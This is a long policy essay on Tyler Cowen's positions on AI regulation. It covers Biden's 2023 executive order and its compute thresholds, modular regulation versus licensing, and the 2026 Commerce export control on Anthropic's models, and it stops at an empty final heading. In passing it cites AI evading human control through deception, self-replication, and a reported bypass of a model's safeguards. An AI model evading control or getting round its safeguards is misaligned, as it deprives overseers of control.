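# Tyler Cowen on Biden's 2023 AI executive order and federal AI policy

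## What Biden's 2023 executive order required of AI developers

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog *Marginal Revolution*. He was a regular columnist for Bloomberg in 2023 and later for The Free Press. In a November 2023 column, he argued against new laws on artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October.

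An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government, and it can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Most of the 2023 order dealt with the government's own work. It directed agencies to write guidelines for testing AI systems, study the effect on jobs, make it easier for skilled researchers to immigrate, and guard against discrimination by algorithms. After a close reading of all of its nearly 20,000 words, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, almost all of them from government employees.

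Section 4.2 was the main exception. There Biden placed duties on the companies themselves.

### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision (finding patterns in data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and worked across many kinds of task. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws for cyberattacks,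 and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities.

These companies had to describe any current or planned training, including its physical and digital security. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters training produces) and how they protected the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done about safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual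 events, and self-replication.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report only its existence, location and total computing power. Another provision, under a different emergency statute, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, but not to get its approval before building or releasing a model, as a licensing rule would. For example, if a developer found in testing that its new model gave real help to an amateur trying to grow a pathogen, it would have had to send the government that result and describe any countermeasures. It could then have released the model the next morning without violating section 4.2, and an official who found the report alarming would have needed some other law to stop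 the release. Section 4.2 set no safety standard that a model had to meet. As Mowshowitz summarized it, you have to report, but you "can do what you want".

Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report test results, but no sentence in it ordered them to run a test. It demanded the results of a model's performance in relevant tests and, for the period before NIST's guidance, only the results of tests "that the company has conducted". A company with nothing to report would have looked bad, and the guidance might have strengthened the expectation that developers would test. Some accounts made the order sound stricter. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, said that anyone building a model significantly more powerful than GPT-4 would have to conduct red-team tests. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research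 centre at Cowen's university, also describes section 4.2 as imposing testing requirements.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand these reports. The act is a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Presidents had stretched it before. As Understanding AI recalled, Donald Trump used it in 2020 to get masks and ventilators made, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production.

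The relevant clause of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person in order to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of what American industry can supply for defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which powerful models are coming, how reliable they are and how well their developers guard them against theft.

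Lawyers at Morrison Foerster were less sure. Their client note, *The AI Executive Order*, left open whether compulsory disclosures of this kind fall within the Act's definition of national defence, although that definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. On the wording alone, a power to study industry covers a survey of AI companies fairly comfortably, but the same clause gives no obvious support to a rule that companies must wait for permission. There were therefore legal as well as practical reasons to choose reporting over licensing.

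### Where the thresholds fell

The order's definition was hard to apply to a model that a company was only planning, because nobody can be certain what a model will be able to do before it exists. Section 4.2 therefore used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. The Commerce Department was to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

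The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, according to Morrison Foerster. That is roughly 1/318 of the general threshold of 10^26. A DNA model trained with the same amount of computation would have exceeded the biological threshold about threefold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the general threshold. That matches what a Biden official reportedly said at the time, that the threshold should exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

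Computing clusters had a separate test. A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second between them, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Morrison Foerster translated this into about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, to take a model up to the general threshold. In practice it would take longer, because no training run uses a cluster's full theoretical speed; at 40 per cent of the maximum the figure is 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same job in about 116 days at full speed. Its owner would have had no cluster to report, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

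### The dispute over compute thresholds

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the compute threshold and called it the light-touch approach. He argued that the abilities of a very general system are hard to predict, so a regulator cannot list the dangerous uses in advance and write a rule for each. The threshold identifies the few laboratories that might need special oversight.

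Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the education company Coursera, expected the reporting requirement to reach beyond a few laboratories. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote. He argued that as computing grew cheaper, small companies without compliance departments would reach the threshold, and that governments' reporting requirements tend to get heavier with time. Ng wanted the rules to apply to applications of AI, not to the general models underneath. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, made the same case with the example of a robot dog carrying a gun and running a small object detector and an ethnicity classifier. It would be a killing machine, he argued, but would need only a tiny fraction of the computation behind a chatbot.

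Mowshowitz replied that a report costs very little compared with training a model on that scale, and challenged critics to say what was hard about filing one. A company with a plainly harmless system could submit a few lines. Mowshowitz also doubted that regulating applications would work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model and use it for anything, so a rule about permitted uses restrains only people willing to obey it. For models that stay on a company's servers, policing uses means checking what every user asks for, which is much more intrusive than monitoring a few enormous training runs. Mowshowitz conceded that regulations often ratchet upwards, and called this the right reason to worry about the order.

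Much of the disagreement is about what makes AI dangerous. Ng and Fan are right that training compute is the wrong thing to measure if the harm comes from people misusing fairly ordinary tools. But if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous wherever it ends up, a rule that applies only once the model is used in an application comes too late.

### The Commerce rule and the models of 2026

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed making the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. Officials would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

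Commerce expected the proposal to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Anthropic's chief executive, and Epoch AI estimates that it used perhaps a third of the computing power that would trigger reporting. Mowshowitz was right that reporting would be a small burden. But the proposal also gave some support to Ng's warning that requirements grow. The 2023 order listed three kinds of information, and less than a year later the Commerce draft added a fourth with no clear limits, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

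President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and a further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every action taken under the 2023 order. Commerce appears neither to have issued a final version of its draft rule nor to have formally withdrawn it. California's law on frontier AI still uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards the total.

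Models began to cross that threshold soon after the revocation. The first, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Training it took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have followed at about 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch marks as speculative. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers mostly keep these numbers secret, so the list is incomplete.

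In 2025 Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ng had this kind of growth in mind, although the projection does not show how many of the developers would be small companies. A later disclosure points to a different weakness, that advanced models can fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported McCandlish's explanation that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the threshold.

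More training compute has also not always produced a much more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that Grok 4 used more training data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A training threshold also does not count the computation used to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers.

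By late 2026, the 10^26 threshold's failure to cover strong models was a bigger problem than its coverage of harmless small companies. Mowshowitz had suggested in 2023 that the threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, and McCandlish expects that figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The European Union already presumes that models above 10^25 pose a systemic risk. But Ng's objection applies more strongly to a lower threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, several of them from developers much smaller than Google or OpenAI, such as Mistral and Inflection.

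## Cowen's 2023 case against new AI laws

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, Cowen linked from *Marginal Revolution* to his new Bloomberg column on how to regulate AI. Newspapers reprinted it in early November, one under the headline *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*. Cowen mentioned the order in one sentence, as one of several signs that AI policy had suddenly become busy, then turned to a meeting at the Senate the week before.

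Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding a series of nine closed forums on AI that autumn. The forum on 24 October was about innovation and lasted three hours. Its 21 speakers included Cowen, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), tension was greatest over how much regulation would be reasonable. Schumer's office published contributions from most of the speakers in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but none from Cowen, so the column is the best record of what he told the senators. It begins with an outline of those remarks, but it is unclear whether he also made its later arguments about regulation at the forum.

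### What Cowen said about the order

Cowen commented only briefly on the order itself. In *Tuesday assorted links* (2023), the post that linked to the column, he listed several reactions to the order and wrote, "I agree with the general perspective of the more negative takes". One of those critics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime", a remark that Mowshowitz collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. But Cowen also asked whether the critics were overrating the order's legality and enforcement.

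Mowshowitz answered that there was nothing to enforce, at least not yet, which is slightly overstated because the reports under section 4.2 were compulsory. Cowen's doubt about legality was reasonable, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster had a similar doubt. But Cowen appears to have published nothing that autumn on the reporting requirement or the compute threshold.

Two other posts from the same week are weaker evidence. On 29 October, before the signing, Cowen posted news of the coming order on *Marginal Revolution* under "Lina Khan, accelerationist". Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission and was known for taking on big technology companies, so the joke may be that rules aimed at large firms would speed up AI by helping their rivals. Cowen then posted a reader's email, *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order* (2023), without comment. Lebron thought the order would embolden OpenAI's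 competitors, push researchers to get more out of less data, and on the whole accelerate AI.

### A faster government

Cowen's outline for the senators was mostly a list of things the government should do. He wanted the United States to admit many more highly skilled foreigners, especially those who work in AI. His examples were Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Mira Murati, the Albanian-born engineer who was then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He thought America might never match China in raw computing power, but that many of the best researchers would rather live in America. He and Biden agreed on skilled immigration, which Biden also told agencies to ease in the 2023 order.

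Cowen expected AI to speed up research in fields such as computational biology and green energy, and he thought federal grants were too slow to keep up. He wanted biomedical funding to work less like the bureaucratic National Institutes of Health and more like the nimbler National Science Foundation. He thought the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was better still, because its programme managers have more authority to take risks with their grants. He also wanted fewer layers of permits and environmental review for semiconductor plants, and faster decisions from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Critics already called the FDA too slow, and Cowen warned that the delays could get much worse if the number of candidate drugs doubled or tripled.

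Suppose an agency can review 100 drugs a year and receives 100. If AI then doubles the number of candidates and the agency works no faster, the queue grows by 100 drugs a year. A drug that arrives at the end of the third year waits three years for its review to begin. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made a related point a year later in *How to Regulate AI Without Stifling Innovation* (2024). He argued that regulators also have to count the harm from slower AI, "such as more cancer deaths because of delayed drug discovery".

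Only some of this programme removes rules. Cowen was also asking for more state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its chosen tasks competently. A DARPA-style manager needs good judgement, and a drug regulator needs better staff or better methods to decide twice as fast without making more mistakes.

### Modular regulation

Cowen proposed to strengthen and rethink what he called modular regulation, under which whichever body already regulates a field also regulates AI in that field. If an AI gives health advice, the federal, state and local bodies that oversee health advice are responsible for it. Laws against fraud and violence also apply. Cowen wanted regulators to start reappraising the existing rules at once, and said the result would sometimes be more regulation and sometimes less.

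The newspaper's headline is therefore a little stronger than Cowen's argument. He opposed regulating or licensing AI services "as entities unto themselves", but revising malpractice law, for instance, would probably take new laws, many of them in the states. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #36: In the Background*, read him as telling Congress not to regulate AI at all, which leaves out the half of his proposal about revising existing laws.

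Much of the 2023 order was close to modular regulation. As Mowshowitz pointed out, outside section 4.2 it dealt almost entirely with particular applications and harms, and left them to existing departments. Someone can accept this approach in principle and still object to most of what the regulators do with it. Thierer disliked the order partly because so many agencies might each add a few rules.

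Two weeks earlier, Cowen had himself disagreed with a regulator who was dealing with AI in his own field, as modular regulation prescribes. Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had said that a market crash caused by AI was "nearly unavoidable" and called for new rules. Cowen (2023), in *Stop Worrying That AI Will Cause a Market Crash*, replied that such fears were considerably exaggerated and that AI probably made a crash less likely. His proposal for modular regulation establishes who should regulate AI in finance but doesn't specify how much they should regulate it.

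Existing rules can also be too strict for a new technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recalls that when somebody planned to try out an AI system in court, California's bar threatened to sue over practising law without a licence. Cowen said that plenty of laws already apply to AI legal advice, as with medical advice, but that they need revising. If legislatures never revise them, modular regulation leaves each profession's old barriers in place.

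Harm that falls under no single field is a harder problem. Suppose criminals use a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's computers. The police can pursue the attackers, and health regulators can demand better security from the hospital, but neither is well placed to oversee the company that built the model. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, accepted that existing frameworks, with at most minor adjustments, might be enough for narrow AI, which is built for one task or field. But he argued that advanced general-purpose systems cut across jurisdictions, and he wanted a central federal authority for them. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI as a technology and not only in its applications, and that legal scholars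 had so far given them little help.

Cowen and Tegmark were thus closer on specialised tools than their reputations suggest, but they disagreed about whether a general model needs its own regulator.

### An AI that diagnoses better than doctors

Cowen himself raised a question that is difficult for modular regulation: should malpractice law apply to the maker of an AI that gives better diagnoses than human doctors but still makes mistakes? He preferred "user beware", as when people look up symptoms on Google, but admitted that the question needed deeper thought.

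Some invented numbers show the attraction. Suppose doctors get 100 of every 1,000 diagnoses wrong and the AI gets 50 wrong. Malpractice law does not punish every error, only care that falls below the professional standard. So suppose that ten of the AI's 50 errors are ones that any competent doctor would have avoided, and that one in a hundred of those ends in damages of $200,000. The cost per diagnosis is then

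10 × 0.01 × $200,000 ÷ 1,000 = $20.

A doctor's fee could cover that cost, but the few cents a chatbot charges for an answer could not. If the company withdrew the chatbot, patients would go back to doctors who make twice as many mistakes, or go without advice. The problem is that the company pays for some of the errors it makes but earns nothing for those it prevents. Furman's principle that regulators should compare AI to humans, "not to the Almighty", applies here.

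"User beware" also has problems in the same example. The company has no legal reason to fix the ten avoidable errors, even if fixing them would be cheap, and the patients it harms get nothing. The comparison with Google is weak too, because a search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote, which a reader can check against one another, while a diagnostic AI composes a single answer for a person who is asking because they cannot judge for themselves.

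Tegmark wanted Congress to write a distinction of this kind into law. Developers of advanced general-purpose AI would be liable for the harm their systems cause. Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect anything an AI generates, even in answer to a user's prompt. One middle course may be to make the company liable only if its AI does worse than doctors overall. That would keep the better product on the market and penalize the company for a bad one, though the patients in the ten avoidable cases would still get no compensation.

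### The case against licensing

By the autumn of 2023 several prominent people had called for AI licensing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May that the country needed a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted something like the FDA's approval process, and in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* he judged that Biden's order fell far short of that. Cowen's argument against licensing applies to proposals like these but not to the order, which required no licence.

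Cowen's main reason was that AI is too general. A drug company seeks approval for a named condition, and a trial can measure how patients with that condition respond. A language model has no such defined use, and its developer cannot foresee what people will do with it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, partly agreed. His 2024 paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, found several reasons to think that approval regulation would fit the risks of frontier AI badly if applied simplistically.

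Cowen added that some harms would be the user's fault, not the company's. That is true when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters, but the argument doesn't apply when a system does damage nobody asked for.

Cowen also thought that licensing regimes tend to sink into "bureaucratic or political squabbling". According to *Guide to SB 1047*, he was among those who gave a related warning during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. They said that new regulators look for things to regulate.

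Cowen was right that few officials have any AI expertise. The policy analyst Vivek Chilukuri, who welcomed the order, also warned of an acute shortage of AI experts in federal agencies. But this is a weaker argument. A government can hire experts, and Cowen, who had just asked for a better FDA and a better system of science grants, proposed nothing similar for the officials who would have to understand AI. The shortage also affects the medical and legal regulators on whom modular regulation depends.

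Cowen was attacking a strict licence that requires proof that an AI will cause no harm or is very unlikely to. Tegmark asked for something milder in most cases. Before releasing a highly capable general-purpose system, a developer would need independent audits and a licence, and would have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Cowen's objection has less force against that test, which resembles the one regulators apply to medicines. It has more force against Tegmark's rule for "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems that far exceed human ability at virtually all mental tasks. These would get no licence until people could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient, which is close to a ban. Tegmark thought this would sacrifice little, because existing kinds of AI could deliver nearly all the benefits that people had so far imagined.

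The two men also drew opposite lessons from the FDA. Tegmark credited the agency with cultivating the world's leading pharmaceutical industry while keeping medicines safe. Cowen pointed to critics who find it slow and conservative. Both could be right, since the reviews that keep bad drugs off the market also delay good ones. Whether that tradeoff is worth making for AI depends largely on how bad the worst accident could be, and they disagreed much more about that.

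### The printing press

Cowen wrote that it would not have been wise, in the early days of the printing press or automation, to demand proof that they were harmless. He had made similar comparisons before in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay for The Free Press that grouped AI with fire, the printing press, the car and the internet as technologies that nobody could stop.

The economist John Cochrane, in a passage reprinted in Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024), describes what followed the invention of the printing press. Martin Luther wrote pamphlet after pamphlet, and the press arguably led to the Reformation, with consequences that included "a century of disastrous warfare". Nobody at the time saw this coming. If a licensing office in Gutenberg's time had required printers to show that their machine was very unlikely to do harm,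 an official who foresaw the wars might have refused the licence, and Europe would have lost cheap books as well.

The printing press example supports Cowen on prediction, but it also supports the other side a good deal. The harm was enormous, and people now count the press as a success because Europe survived the wars and has had centuries to enjoy the gains. The authorities of the time also did not wait and see, since the church censored widely where it could. The comparison is a good argument against a rule that a chatbot must never produce anything harmful, but a much weaker one against the fear of a system that acts in ways its makers cannot control, because a press prints only what somebody sets in type.

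### Waiting for the risks to show

Cowen wrote that the United States "might consider" general AI rules once people have worked out what AI is best used for, the industry is fairly stable, the risks are better known, and it is clear whether American companies have kept their lead over China. Until then, market experiments are most valuable because nobody yet knows which uses are best, and a law would be based on guesses.

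*Cochrane's Law*, by Sooran, quotes a fuller version of this argument from Cochrane. Cochrane argues that looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power all had dangerous side effects, but that "there has always been time to learn" and people dealt with the dangers as they appeared. In Cochrane's view, a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rule book for the Boeing 737.

That argument works for aeroplanes, because a crash kills the people on board, investigators study the wreck, and the next aeroplane is safer. It also works for AI, as long as people can still correct every mistake. If one mistake might leave them unable to, the record of earlier technologies offers little reassurance, because it doesn't include a mistake of that kind. Mowshowitz complained that Cowen had not mentioned existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and had offered no arguments, so that there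 was "nothing to respond to". The second complaint is unfair, since Cowen gave several reasons, but the column does leave out his opponents' main reason for acting early.

Other objections to waiting do not depend on human extinction. Tegmark told the senators about Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, after which the country authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. An industry that is not properly regulated early may get much worse regulation after a disaster. This is a serious reply to Cowen because it appeals to innovation as well as safety. But the example supports Tegmark less clearly than he suggested, because American reactors already needed federal licences in 1979, and tighter regulation after the accident helped make new plants so expensive.

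*Managing 'A.I.' Risks*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, responded to writers other than Cowen who called AI regulation premature. It argued that rules become harder to make as industries grow and businesses become giants. This objection is also relevant to Cowen's condition that the industry should first be stable, because a stable AI industry might well consist of a few very rich companies, each with a strong interest in how Congress writes the law.

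In March 2023, Tegmark's institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Cowen (2023) replied in April, in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, that a pause would achieve very little. He argued that it would politicise AI, damage national security and perhaps drive talent out of leading American companies, and that politicians might extend it indefinitely. These drawbacks of acting early matter even to someone who takes the dangers seriously, but they don't establish whether there will be time to act later.

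That November, Cowen (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* that AI was "no more dangerous than the many other existential risks", such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war. This is an odd argument for waiting. Governments can't regulate volcanoes, but they control nuclear weapons and the materials for making them very tightly, and they don't wait for a war before doing so.

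Cowen had also asked in April what kind of proof would ever be enough to end a pause. His own conditions for general rules raise the same question, because he set no date and did not say how to judge when the industry is stable enough or the risks well enough known. Knowledge of the risks depends partly on test results that only the developers have. A reporting requirement would give the government some of those results without making anyone wait for permission, but Cowen's column discusses only existing law and licensing.

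## Cowen on the Trump administration's AI policy

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending the requirement that AI developers report their training plans and test results to the Commerce Department. Less than 17 months later, the department used an export law to take two of the world's most capable models off the market. Cowen preferred Trump's early approach to what he expected Democrats would have done, but thought the later step could cripple AI progress.

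### The 2025 plan and the fight over state laws

Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to draw up a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). They published the plan in July. It promised faster permits for data centres, much as Cowen had asked in 2023 for chip plants to need fewer permits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, disliked the rhetoric but thought the proposals were far better than expected.

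That summer, Republicans in Congress also tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the sponsors cut the period to five years and exempted laws that apply to everyone before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. LawAI objects that the provision would have eliminated nearly all state rules aimed at AI without replacing them.

Cowen's modular regulation doesn't settle whether he should support a federal override. It relies partly on the state bodies that oversee medicine and law, but many of their rules apply to everyone and would have survived an override. His remark in February 2026 that "Federalism will harm us" doesn't settle it either, because he was talking about the layers of local rules that stop people building things, and he added that he generally favours federalism.

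Cowen had already criticised Trump on a related matter in his October 2025 Free Press column, *Donald Trump's Worst Idea*, about the president's attempts to control big American companies, from Intel to mining firms.

### The interview with two Biden officials

On 19 February 2026, Cowen gave his overall view of the administration's AI policy on a podcast hosted by Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Jon Finer, Sullivan's former deputy. In the episode, *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), Finer said that about 10,000 people with science and engineering doctorates had left the federal government in Trump's first year back. Cowen agreed that the loss of talent and the poorer funding of science were big setbacks for state capacity, but said, "I prefer Trump AI policies to what we would've gotten from the Democrats."

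Cowen liked the administration's effort to use AI within the government and the lack of restrictions, though he had not yet seen any gains. He also gave Trump's people some credit on energy, where the United States has to get around local opposition to building. He hoped AI would matter more than everything the administration was doing badly, but said he wouldn't bet on it.

Cowen was comparing Trump's record with a hypothetical Democratic policy, and he named no rule that a President Harris would have imposed. Biden's order had required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. Cowen was speaking four months before the Trump administration took any model offline, so his preference did not take that decision into account.

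Cowen had favoured Biden's controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and he said he would keep them. He expected their value to fade because China would catch up anyway, but said that "limited gains are better than no gains". He doubted that even a large American lead would last or help much. It might give the United States two or three years in which it could be sure of defending Taiwan, after which both sides would be in the same position as before, but with more destructive weapons.

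Cowen's sharpest criticism concerned political pressure on business. New defence companies such as Palantir and Anduril had made him more hopeful about military procurement, but he thought such firms would find it harder to survive when the government demanded political loyalty. He called this "right now a big issue with the company, Anthropic".

He was referring to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Hoover Institution's introduction to a podcast on the dispute, defence officials wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, including in classified operations, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Cowen saw a loyalty test, but one can also read it as an ordinary contract dispute, in which a customer refuses to let its supplier decide how it uses the product.

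### The arms race column

On 15 March Cowen published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued that the United States should neither nationalise AI nor slow it down. He said that private companies had built the best models, even in China, that top researchers earned tens of millions of dollars, which no government would pay, and that bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies that employed them.

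This is somewhat at odds with the February interview. If a lead of two or three years is worth so little, it is not obvious why America should try so hard to keep one. Cowen most likely fears being behind more than he values being ahead. He had told Sullivan that he would be "extremely uncomfortable" if China had the edge, although he acknowledged that China might also cure cancer.

The end of the column, which Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race*, is less favorable to the administration. He wrote that the biggest risk was that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself", rather than a risk from AI companies, and he gave the Vietnam War as an example. He wanted fast technical progress and capitalism, careful military buying, and some of the anti-war suspicion of government that the New Left and libertarians shared in the 1960s and 70s.

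The column was about how America might act abroad if unconstrained, not a prediction of what Commerce would do to Anthropic in June. But it does distinguish Cowen from people who oppose AI regulation because they trust the American state to use AI well.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The administration published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, but by June Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their top models for review up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare (October 2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had called for an "FDA for AI", but the administration walked that back, according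 to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*

Anthropic wanted something stricter than a voluntary review. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Two days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

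David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, defended the decision. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026), he wrote that Fable was the same model as Mythos with safeguards added. He argued that if the safeguards failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would have them. He also said that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or take the model down. According to The Spectator Australia, Anthropic replied that nobody had given it specific flaws to fix and that it had never refused to fix anything.

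The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If officials described a bypass in general terms and demanded a remedy, they could honestly say they had asked for a fix, and Anthropic could honestly say it had received nothing specific. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts that someone had apparently bypassed the safeguards soon after release, though Anthropic denied it. Even a real bypass would not show how much dangerous help a user could get from it, and under Sacks's standard the size of the flaw was irrelevant.

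Cowen responded in The Free Press with *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, writing that the government had crossed a new line by declaring a model too dangerous for unrestricted use, and that such a move "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world". He had tried Fable himself and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. He gave both sides' accounts and called the danger of a partly bypassed Fable debatable.

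The board seat is a good reason to check his account of the facts against other people's, but a weaker reason to dismiss his opinion, which follows closely from what he wrote about licensing in 2023.

The shutdown lasted 19 days. In late June, Commerce let about 100 named American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, use the models again, while OpenAI faced the same restrictions on its own new models, as Evans (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. So the order did not cripple AI progress during the shutdown. Any lasting damage will come from developers and investors now having to expect another letter.

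### Chips and models

Cowen wanted to keep export controls on chips but objected to an export control on a model. These views are consistent as long as the objection isn't that export controls never work.

An American ban on selling advanced chips to China still lets a company in Texas buy them, and the government publishes the list of controlled goods in advance. Unlike these controls, the June directive on foreign nationals cut off Americans too because, as Cowen pointed out, Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign nationals from everyone else. A chip that has left the country is also hard to get back, while a hosted model stays on the company's servers, where the company can block an account or repair a safeguard later.

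But part of Cowen's reasoning supports controlling models. He told Sullivan and Finer that Chinese developers "distill from our models", which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Denying them access to Fable would slow this. If limited gains justify a chip control, they also support a model control. His position is consistent if he objects to the breadth and suddenness of the June order. He would then have less reason to oppose a control with published criteria that applied only to China, or one that covered only a model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are stolen.

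Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further than Cowen and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. They think the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do.

### Licensing without a licensing law

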